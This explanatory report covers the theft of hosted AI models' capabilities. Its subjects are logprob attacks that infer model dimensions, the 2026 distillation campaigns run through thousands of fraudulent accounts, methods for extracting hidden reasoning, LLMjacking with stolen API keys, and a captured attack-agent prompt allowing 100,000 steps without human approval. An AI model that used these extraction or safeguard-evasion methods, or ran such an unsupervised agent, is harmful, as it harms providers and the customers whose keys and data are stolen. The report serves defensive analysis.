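In a 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues narrow down the unknown matrix G. Most models rescale h to a fixed length just before the final layer, which places every possible h on a sphere. W stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, whose shape reveals how W stretches it. The method worked on a model with one million weights and a width of 64.

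This attack recovers only the final layer, and it becomes impractical for larger models because the cost of collecting scores grows faster than the cube of the width. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting them would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-weight model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Fitting the ellipsoid for that last model would take thousands of years with their software, though they warn that this is a rough extrapolation.

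Carlini and colleagues had suggested another way to find G. Companies often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, and only the right G would turn the substitute into numbers that fit such a format exactly. Searching for it is extremely hard in general. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, used a related idea to identify the number format of a model's scores from a single API call. They looked for a constant they could add back to all 20 logprobs to get values the format can represent. They found 32-bit scores in GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and a 16-bit format in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A model may store its weights in a different format from its scores, so this doesn't solve the problem of finding G.

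*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the width can leak even without logit bias. Its attack, NightVision, needs only the logprob of the token that the model outputs. It sends strange prompts, such as mixtures of scripts and emoji, so that no next token is much more likely than the rest. It repeats each prompt up to a million times, until the same large set of tokens has appeared for many prompts. The attacker then has a complete table of scores for those tokens and can estimate the width from the table's rank. To estimate the number of layers, NightVision measures how much longer the model takes to respond as prompts get longer.

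On 32 open-weight models, the width estimates were off by 23% on average, and exactly right for four. For models above 3 billion weights, estimates of the number of layers and the total size were off by about 50%. The attack typically needed 100 billion to a trillion tokens per model. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a rough estimate of a model's dimensions would cost $100,000 to $1 million. Ellis and colleagues ran the attack on models they served themselves, so it may work less well against a busy commercial service, where response times vary for many other reasons.

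Researchers proved in 2025 that someone who sees the full list of probabilities can efficiently copy certain models. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) points out that commercial APIs typically return only the top 5 or 20 probabilities, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

### What customers can still see, and what they lost

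Access to logprobs now varies by provider and model. In late 2025 Finlayson and colleagues called OpenAI the only major provider to offer them, and only for a handful of models. *What do your logits know?* (2026) says that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models return the top 20. OpenAI still documents logit bias, which ranges from −100 to 100, in a help article. But Microsoft tells its Azure customers that neither logit bias nor logprobs work with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

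Even where OpenAI's newer models return logprobs, the feature has been unreliable. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested several GPT-5 models with reasoning turned off. They could get the logprob of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives caused server errors on GPT-5.2 and some later models. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. It isn't clear whether these limits are meant to prevent extraction.

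Honest customers have lost a convenient measure of confidence. Suppose the law firm's program sorts contracts into five types, labelled A to E. Before March 2024, it could use logit bias to force all five labels into the reported list, then compare their logprobs and send close calls to a lawyer. The later increase to 20 logprobs probably helped, since the five labels would often be among them, but it doesn't help with a model that returns no logprobs. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user asks whether logprobs will return and how else to score confidence.

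Logprobs also help customers check what they are paying for. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) studies how to detect changes to a hosted model by sending the same short prompt repeatedly and comparing the logprobs of a single token. Such a test might have given Anthropic's customers firmer evidence of the August 2025 fault. Without logprobs, a customer has to compare many written answers, which takes longer and may miss small changes.

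Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that this openness was worth more than the secrets it exposed, and recommended no change to the APIs. They were right about the known extraction attacks, since nobody has shown that a competitor gains much from learning a model's width or final layer. Distillation gives providers a better reason to restrict logprobs, because logprobs contain more information for training a rival model than text alone, though a rival can still train on the text.

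## Copying a model's abilities through false accounts: the distillation campaigns of 2026

A company can distil a hosted model by training its own model on the hosted model's answers, without seeing the weights or the logprobs. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models this way, using thousands of accounts opened under false identities.

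### How answers become training data

In distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a teacher model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as a cheap way to pass skills from a large model to a smaller one. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the student's developer collects prompts and the teacher's answers, then adjusts the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce each token of those answers. With enough examples, the student also starts to handle new prompts of the same kind as the teacher would. According to the brief, how good the student gets depends partly on how many answers the developer can obtain and how much computing power the developer has.

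A student model learns more from some answers than from others. Suppose the prompt asks why a program crashes. If the answer gives only the corrected line of code, the student learns the fix but not how to find it. If the answer includes the teacher model's reasoning, the student is also trained on the wrong guesses and the evidence that ruled them out. If the teacher used tools, the transcript shows which files it opened, which tests it ran and what it did when a test failed. The student can imitate those steps on programs outside its training data.

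In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and its developer rewards the better attempts. The developer can also use a strong rival model here, both to judge the attempts and to write the tasks.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a study of how much a teacher model's reasoning helps a student model learn from it. OpenAI trained copies of one student model on coding and defensive security work. One group saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the others saw only what customers normally see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and tool use. After supervised fine-tuning, the students that saw the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, exact reasoning helped only when the student could use the most computing power tested, and with less computing power the student trained without it did better,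 according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning can limit what a copy learns. That conclusion is fair, but the study also suggests that a distiller can do quite well with the material every customer receives.

### What a distilled copy lacks

| | Stolen weights | Distilled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | All of the original's | Mainly those that the collected answers cover, often weaker |
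| What the copier still needs | Computers to run the model | A model of its own and the computing power to train it |
| Safeguards | Training to refuse harmful requests, which the thief can undo | Only what the copier adds |
| What leaves the provider's servers | Terabytes that should never leave | Ordinary answers |

Distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. But it can copy selected skills into a smaller model that costs less to run, which may be all a competitor wants.

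AI companies worry most about the missing safeguards, or at least emphasize them most in their public arguments. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, claims that a distilled model can help someone reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either. The company argues that this happens because general reasoning ability improves performance on nearly every task. It cited its own research for this but gave no measurements.

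Limits on outbound traffic don't help against distillation. If each of 16 million answers were 1,000 tokens long, or about 4 kilobytes, they would total 64 gigabytes. That is far less than the weights of a frontier model, and the provider would have sent all of it intentionally in response to user requests.

### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

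| Company | Exchanges | Share | Main targets | Evidence that Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, and grading other answers | Request metadata led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 20% | Tool use, coding, computer control, vision | Metadata matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

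Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Others asked for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these answers to train its own models to avoid censored subjects.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The three companies therefore bought access from proxy services, resellers that open accounts in bulk and pass other people's requests through them. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation prompts with requests from unrelated customers. The networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and the cloud companies that sell Claude, and they replaced accounts that Anthropic banned.

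Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions, which it based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies having seen the same actors on their own services. The metadata that led to named researchers seems to be the strongest evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic did not publish it. Some of the other evidence is weaker. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This fits distillation, but many honest customers also switch to a new model on its first day.

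Other developers made similar accusations that month. According to the online journal Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to harvest answers, and Google described attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. These reports make Anthropic's accusations more believable, though all three companies compete with the firms they accused.

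### Why limits on single accounts miss a campaign

The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted. Over one month, 670 exchanges would be about 22 a day, no more than a busy office worker might send. A cap of 100 a day wouldn't affect an account sending at that rate, but it would block many honest programmers.

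Later campaigns are easier to compare because the companies reported how long each one lasted. Anthropic's September report includes figures for Moonshot, the electronics company Xiaomi and the internet company Alibaba. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September, describes an attempt in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The attempt peaked on 24 and 25 July, when over 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests, according to *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* in Tom's Hardware.

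| Activity | Exchanges or requests | Accounts or users | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July attempt on OpenAI's models | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 2 days | 2 |
| Moonshot's requests to Claude | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi's requests to Claude | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
| Alibaba's busiest day on Claude | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | 860 |

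No sensible cap on requests per account would have stopped the first three campaigns. Alibaba's accounts were much busier, each sending a request about every 100 seconds around the clock. A cap might have slowed them, but coding tools send many requests for each instruction from a programmer, so a low cap would also block legitimate work. Alibaba could also have met a cap of 430 requests a day per account by using twice as many accounts.

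Repeated, similar prompts revealed the campaigns. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. One such request is not suspicious, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. OpenAI also found more users by searching for similar prompts, and eventually counted over 15,000 users, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*.

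### Answers collected from other people's requests

By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, about nine times the total Anthropic had reported in February for three companies. Each of Alibaba's prompts included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic said Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models.

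Some companies took prompts from their own users, whose real tasks make good training material. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi answered its users with its own model but later replayed their conversations through Claude.

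Other answers came from intermediaries. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

The people whose requests ended up at Anthropic had little chance of knowing that they had. One engineer who thought he was using Kimi exposed live passwords from several major Chinese companies. An IT worker who used DeepSeek exposed credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic's account of these cases shows that a provider examining traffic for distillation can learn a great deal, including the secrets of people who never chose to be its customers.

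### The US government's advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

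| Company | Period | Models it distilled include | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Training Kimi K2 and K3, among other uses |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude Opus and Sonnet, GPT-5 | Improving Qwen |
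| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Opus and Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro | Improving M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Improving Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing reasoning |

Parts of this list look careless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1 and after the period in which DeepSeek supposedly used the model. DeepSeek's later updates to R1 and V3 may explain the entry, but the dates don't fit. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to be cautious about the details.

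The agencies called for stronger identity checks and recommended that AI companies look for suspicious prompts and accounts, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share what they find with other model providers, cloud companies and resellers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike.

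Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A law firm's program that summarises contracts overnight has no idle periods, and a start-up may reach its limit on the day it launches a product.

That makes the advice on altering answers risky. The agencies suggest that a provider could limit the depth of reasoning, vary its style, or route suspects to a weaker model without telling them. A distiller may well notice, because the agencies describe Chinese companies testing the quality of answers to detect such measures, but an honest law firm that was wrongly suspected probably wouldn't, and would go on relying on worse summaries. Providers should alter answers only in confirmed cases.

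### Checking identities and linking accounts

Identity checks make each false account more expensive. By its February disclosure, Anthropic had tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, which distillers had exploited most. By September, its systems could require proof of identity when an account showed signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and ban the account if the holder provided none.

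These checks don't work well against organised resellers, who use false identities, stolen payment cards and API keys taken from legitimate customers. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

Strict checks also deter honest customers, some of whom have good reasons not to send identity documents to an AI company. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described this as a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use. Anthropic checks accounts only after a warning sign, which spares most customers the checks but makes the quality of the warning signs more important.

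Linking accounts to each other is more promising, because a distiller can't easily coordinate thousands of them without leaving common traces. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns. Anthropic now tries to attribute a group of accounts to one organisation and ban them together.

When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Some accounts in the second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a link between two accounts may show only that they use the same reseller. A provider also can't see the part of a campaign that runs through a competitor. Sharing information, as the agencies recommend, addresses this problem, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say they do it.

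### Classifiers and their mistakes

Anthropic and OpenAI also use classifiers, programs that estimate whether a request is part of an extraction attempt. False alarms are a problem because honest customers greatly outnumber distillers. Suppose a service has 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 false ones, and its classifier catches 90% of the false accounts but flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It would flag 21,600 false accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so nearly a third of the flagged accounts would be honest.

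Anthropic's September report gives no error rate for its classifiers. OpenAI said it had acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, but that figure doesn't show how often those actions were correct.

Attackers can also search for gaps in a model's defences. One company sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority, and the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Even if each technique had only a 0.2% chance of working, a search of that size would find about 24 working techniques on average. A provider therefore needs to detect the search as well as block individual requests.

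Finding patterns also requires the provider to keep and examine prompts. Some customers buy zero data retention, a promise that the provider won't store prompts and answers after processing a request. The covert research platform that Anthropic banned in May had used zero data retention to hide its content. Anthropic wants to retain enough data to identify misuse, at least for its models' most sensitive biological abilities. A law firm might reasonably refuse, since its contracts would stay on someone else's servers to help catch other customers' misuse.

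### Withholding the reasoning

Developers increasingly hide a model's full reasoning and show customers a summary. To avoid storing the full version, a provider can send it in encrypted form to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. In August 2026, researchers from the University of Tübingen and other institutions showed that a weaker model from the same company could be made to reveal this encrypted reasoning. The method worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies then changed their APIs. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek had also found ways to recover hidden reasoning by replaying it in a new conversation.

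Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that researchers disclosed another flaw in OpenAI's API in October 2026, three days after OpenAI fixed it. The flaw had left hidden reasoning open to reuse.

OpenAI's newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, discard hidden reasoning if someone edits the earlier messages it was based on. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read it either, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. OpenAI tested its defences with automated attacks from six models:

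| Reasoning that the attacker tried to recover | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed both the defences and the test. The October flaw involved a feature that OpenAI's August repairs hadn't covered, and a company can miss that kind of gap when it tests its own defences. OpenAI also has to extend the protections to companies that host its models, since attackers may target those companies instead.

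Even when a provider hides its model's reasoning, a distiller can ask the model for a new explanation, as DeepSeek did when it asked Claude to reconstruct the steps behind a finished answer. The provider can train its model to refuse such requests, but students, programmers and lawyers often have good reasons to make them.

Paying customers also lose out when a model's reasoning is hidden. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them when a model carries out long tasks by itself. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it may be the first sign that the model has stopped following instructions, giving someone a chance to intervene before it, for example, deletes a database. Summaries preserve some of this benefit if they include the warning signs.

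### Watermarks in answers

A watermark could provide evidence of copying after a rival has released its model. The provider makes its model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that only the provider can recognise. A student model trained on enough of these answers may pick up the same preference, which the provider can then look for in the student's answers.

The distiller can weaken a watermark by having another model rewrite the answers before training. Code also leaves less room for a watermark than prose because it allows less freedom in word choice, and coding was one of the main skills these campaigns targeted. Even clear detection of a watermark might not prove a covert campaign, because a rival may have collected AI-written text that people had published online. Anthropic doesn't list watermarks among its defences. They can't prevent copying and seem most useful for supporting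 evidence from account records.

### Is it theft?

Reuters noted in its investigation that distillation is not illegal in itself and that companies in many countries use it. US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in July 2026. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

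Moonshot denied that month that Kimi K3 was a product of distillation, before Anthropic and OpenAI published their more detailed accusations in September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported the February accusations without a reply from any of the three companies.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended distillation as an important principle of open-source AI and warned that restricting it would put the US at a disadvantage, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*. American companies also distill each other's models. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

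Many people found Anthropic's complaint hard to sympathise with. Authors had accused the company of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models, and in September 2025 it settled their lawsuit for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The charge of double standards is fair if Anthropic is objecting to training on another's work without permission, but weaker if it is objecting to false identities and stolen payment cards, which would be wrong whatever the buyer did with the answers. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers also have a grievance if those companies secretly sent customer data to Anthropic.

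The developers have an interest in making distillation sound important. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China, and argued in February that Chinese companies' progress depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models. If so, that progress doesn't show that the export limits have failed. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, likewise argues that distillation helps China's AI industry stay closer behind the American one.

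Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in an April memo that China was distilling American models on an industrial scale but that the copies lacked the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also argued that the copies' abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right about these limits, distillation is less of a threat than his memo's main accusation implies.

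The U.S. government has threatened sanctions over covert distillation that amounts to theft. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that its plans would frighten Chinese companies, and by July he had published *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). Resellers quickly replace banned accounts, which supports his view.

Nobody outside the accused companies can measure how much their models gained. The number of exchanges is a poor guide, because a developer may discard most of them, and a few good examples can matter more than many ordinary ones. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But measuring the effect on Kimi K3 would require a second version of the model, trained the same way but without Claude's answers.

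In a more indirect test, the Tübingen researchers gave several open-weight models 90 questions and the first few words of a proprietary model's hidden reasoning, then compared how each continued. For some prompts, Kimi K3's output was strikingly similar to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and an American one showed no such similarity to Claude. The researchers said that their work could not show that distillation was the cause, and K3 might have learned some of the same phrasing from published transcripts. Moonshot could help settle the question by letting an independent examiner inspect K3's training data, and Anthropic could strengthen its case by showing the same examiner its account records.

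## Stolen customer keys and open gateways: the trade in hijacked model access

Distillers send some of their prompts with API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Other people want those keys too, because they can't afford the models or because their requests would get their own accounts closed. Security companies use the term LLMjacking, from LLM (large language model), for both running a model on access that someone else pays for and selling that access.

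### How Storm-2139 sold other people's access

In December 2024 Microsoft filed a lawsuit in Virginia against ten unidentified people over the abuse of AI services, including its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. It calls the group Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) announced that the company had amended its complaint in February 2025 to name the main developers of the group's tools. Information Security Buzz lists four people, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

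Microsoft alleges that the scheme worked like this:

1. Members collected credentials that Microsoft's customers had left exposed. A Microsoft lawyer said the group had "scraped" them from public sources, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme*.
2. "Creators" wrote software that used the credentials to reach the AI services and get round their safeguards.
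3. "Providers" distributed the software and sold access. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* reports that the group also supplied detailed instructions for making illicit content.
4. Users made the content, which included sexual images of celebrities and other people without their consent.

The keys came from several customers, including American companies, according to Masterhacks' *Microsoft expone a los hackers de LLMjacking detrás del esquema de abuso*. Microsoft obtained a court order to seize a website that the group apparently relied on.

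None of this required breaking into Microsoft, because a program can open a properly encrypted connection to the real service with a stolen key that the provider issued to a paying customer. Microsoft was more likely to notice what the users were asking for than who they were, so the group also needed tools to get around Microsoft's safeguards.

### How resellers use stolen keys

By 2026 the trade had become more specialised. According to Google's threat researchers, some criminals break into companies and others run "LLM Mixers", services that pool and resell stolen access (Help Net Security, *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, 2026). One mixer, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250.

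Google believes Jet Night can profit at that price only by using stolen keys. The low price alone would be weak evidence, but Google also identified someone who supplied the service with stolen keys. That supplier made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

A mixer forwards each subscriber's prompt using one of its stolen keys. The security company Sysdig found one such service with 55 keys for DeepSeek's models alone, according to Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*. Spreading the requests over many keys keeps each victim's bill small enough to escape notice.

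Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, tracked two companies' stolen keys after a hosting platform was breached. Half an hour after each theft, someone tested the key with a single request from a home internet address that was being used to test several organisations' keys at once. One key was then used for between 14 and 120 calls a day, probably to check that it still worked. On the fourth day, someone began using it to make about 800,000 calls to Amazon's Bedrock over 30 hours, and roughly 90% succeeded. The other key turned up after a week in what looked like a resale operation, which made 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, of which over a million succeeded.

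The victims could have replaced their keys during the quiet days, but they had little reason to. The first test was a single small request, and even 120 calls a day could go unnoticed on a busy account. The provider could see that the address that sent the test was using keys from several unrelated companies, which is much more suspicious. Some honest intermediaries also use many customers' keys, but they are unlikely to do so from a home connection.

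### Keys taken from hosting companies and software packages

Criminals still collect keys from public code and infected computers. In autumn 2026 they also broke into companies that store keys for many customers. Developers often keep keys in environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts, so a company that hosts the program has to store the keys too.

An intruder was inside the systems of Railway, an American hosting company, on 20 and 21 October. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* summarises Railway's incident report. The intruder used a previously unknown flaw to take a credential from the machines that build customers' software. The credential was meant for tasks such as uploading finished software, but an internal system accepted it for much more and exposed a copy of Railway's source code. Using the code, the intruder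 found a configuration mistake and, through it, reached a machine that could decrypt customers' environment variables.

The intruder decrypted variables from up to 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85% of the total, and searched their names for ones that matched AI providers' keys. The thieves, or whoever bought the keys, ran up about $740,000 in charges. Railway suspects the buyers wanted the keys for distillation but hasn't proved it. OpenCode, a coding tool that stores its users' keys, also described a theft on 16 October as a distillation attack, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026).

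Wiz eventually listed 15 AI developer platforms that had disclosed security incidents that autumn. It found no flaw common to all of them and too little evidence to blame a single group.

LiteLLM is another attractive target. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* explains that companies use this open-source gateway to store their keys for every AI provider and to route prompts to those providers. On 21 October attackers published a malicious version of it. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* traces the attack to a master key that someone on the project accidentally published in May. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. In October the attackers used it to obtain a login token belonging to the owner of the project's GitHub account, then took tokens from two engineers. They used one token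 to start the release and another to approve it.

The poisoned version was available for less than two hours and received about 49,000 downloads. It contained a program that ran whenever the Python programming language started, even if nobody opened LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) says the program searched for cloud credentials, login files for AI coding tools and the provider keys stored in LiteLLM's database. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

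On 17 November, attackers used the same trick with Microsoft's agent-framework, a toolkit for building AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks). They published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* points out that checking the project's name wouldn't have helped developers, because both versions came from Microsoft's genuine publishing account.

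PyPI blocked one version after 31 minutes and the other after about eight. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates that people downloaded them about 150 times. Wiz examined the web page that received the stolen data and found only three real victims, according to Hackaday (2026). The page kept only 50 messages, so there may have been other victims.

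### Servers that answer anyone

If a company's gateway accepts prompts from strangers, a thief can use the model without stealing a key. The gateway forwards the thief's prompt to the provider with the company's own key, and the company pays for the answer.

In May 2026 the security company Intruder looked for AI servers that had been left open this way. It reported in The Hacker News that it sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 servers running Ollama, a popular program for serving models, and that about 1,600 of them (31%) answered without requiring a login. Across all the servers, Intruder counted 518 models that were really connections to well-known frontier models, many of them paid services from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Intruder sells scanning for such mistakes, but it explains them convincingly by pointing out that many of the AI programs it examined don't require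 a login unless the owner turns one on.

Even a login may not keep attackers out. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, described a server that one of its researchers had put behind a Google login in March. The researcher had used AI to write the software, and a bug silently switched off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker got an API key by asking one of the AI agents on the server for it, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. The attacker used $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, which METR didn't notice because it routinely runs large experiments.

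Criminals find open servers quickly. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* reports that a search engine for internet-connected devices found one researcher's decoy within three hours, and that probes of its abilities began an hour later. Some scanners send every server a question about how many states the United States has, which researchers recorded 27,000 times, according to IT Brew. The answer shows whether a model is present and can help identify it, which is useful to anyone compiling a list for resale.

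Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a network that began hijacking access to AI models in late 2025. One part scanned for open servers, another tested them, and an online shop sold access to more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price.

In October 2026 the security company Symantec reported on a decoy it had set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*. Most of the requests were scans for models, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for exposed configuration files.

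One request contained the full instructions for an attack agent. The agent's operators had mistaken the decoy for a working model and wanted it to plan break-ins. The instructions described about 74 tools and allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The agent was to scan the internet for targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency-mining software.

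Symantec's decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so we can't tell from them how well the agent works. But another security company, Zenity, also reports in *Proof Over Prediction* that it recorded criminals using other people's AI servers to run agents against real targets. The criminals save money and stay anonymous this way, and any API keys their agents steal could give them more models to run the agents on.

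### Credentials that a thief can't simply copy

A thief can copy a customer's key, run code on the customer's machine or use an open gateway, and in each case the provider receives a valid request. Requests made with a copied key usually come from the thief's computer, while those made by the other two methods come from the customer's own machine.

A bearer key works from any computer because the program sends the whole secret with every request. The alternative is to bind the credential to a private key that the program never sends. RFC 9449, an internet standard from 2023 known as DPoP, does this with signed requests. If the law firm's provider used it, a request would work like this:

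1. The firm's program creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and can show the public key to anyone.
2. The program logs in to the provider and proves that it has the private key. The provider issues an access token tied to a fingerprint of the public key.
3. For each request, the program writes a short proof containing the type of request, the web address it is going to, the time, a number it has not used before and a fingerprint of the token. It signs the proof with the private key.
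4. The program sends the token, the proof and the prompt over an encrypted connection.
5. The provider checks the signature and confirms that the public key matches the token. It also checks that the proof is recent, is meant for this address and has not been used before.

Someone who copies the token can't sign new proofs, and an old proof soon becomes useless. The signature doesn't cover the prompt, so the encrypted connection still has to protect it.

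Mutual TLS gives similar protection when the connection opens. The provider presents its certificate as usual, and the customer's program presents its own and signs a record of the exchange with its private key. The signature is valid only for that connection.

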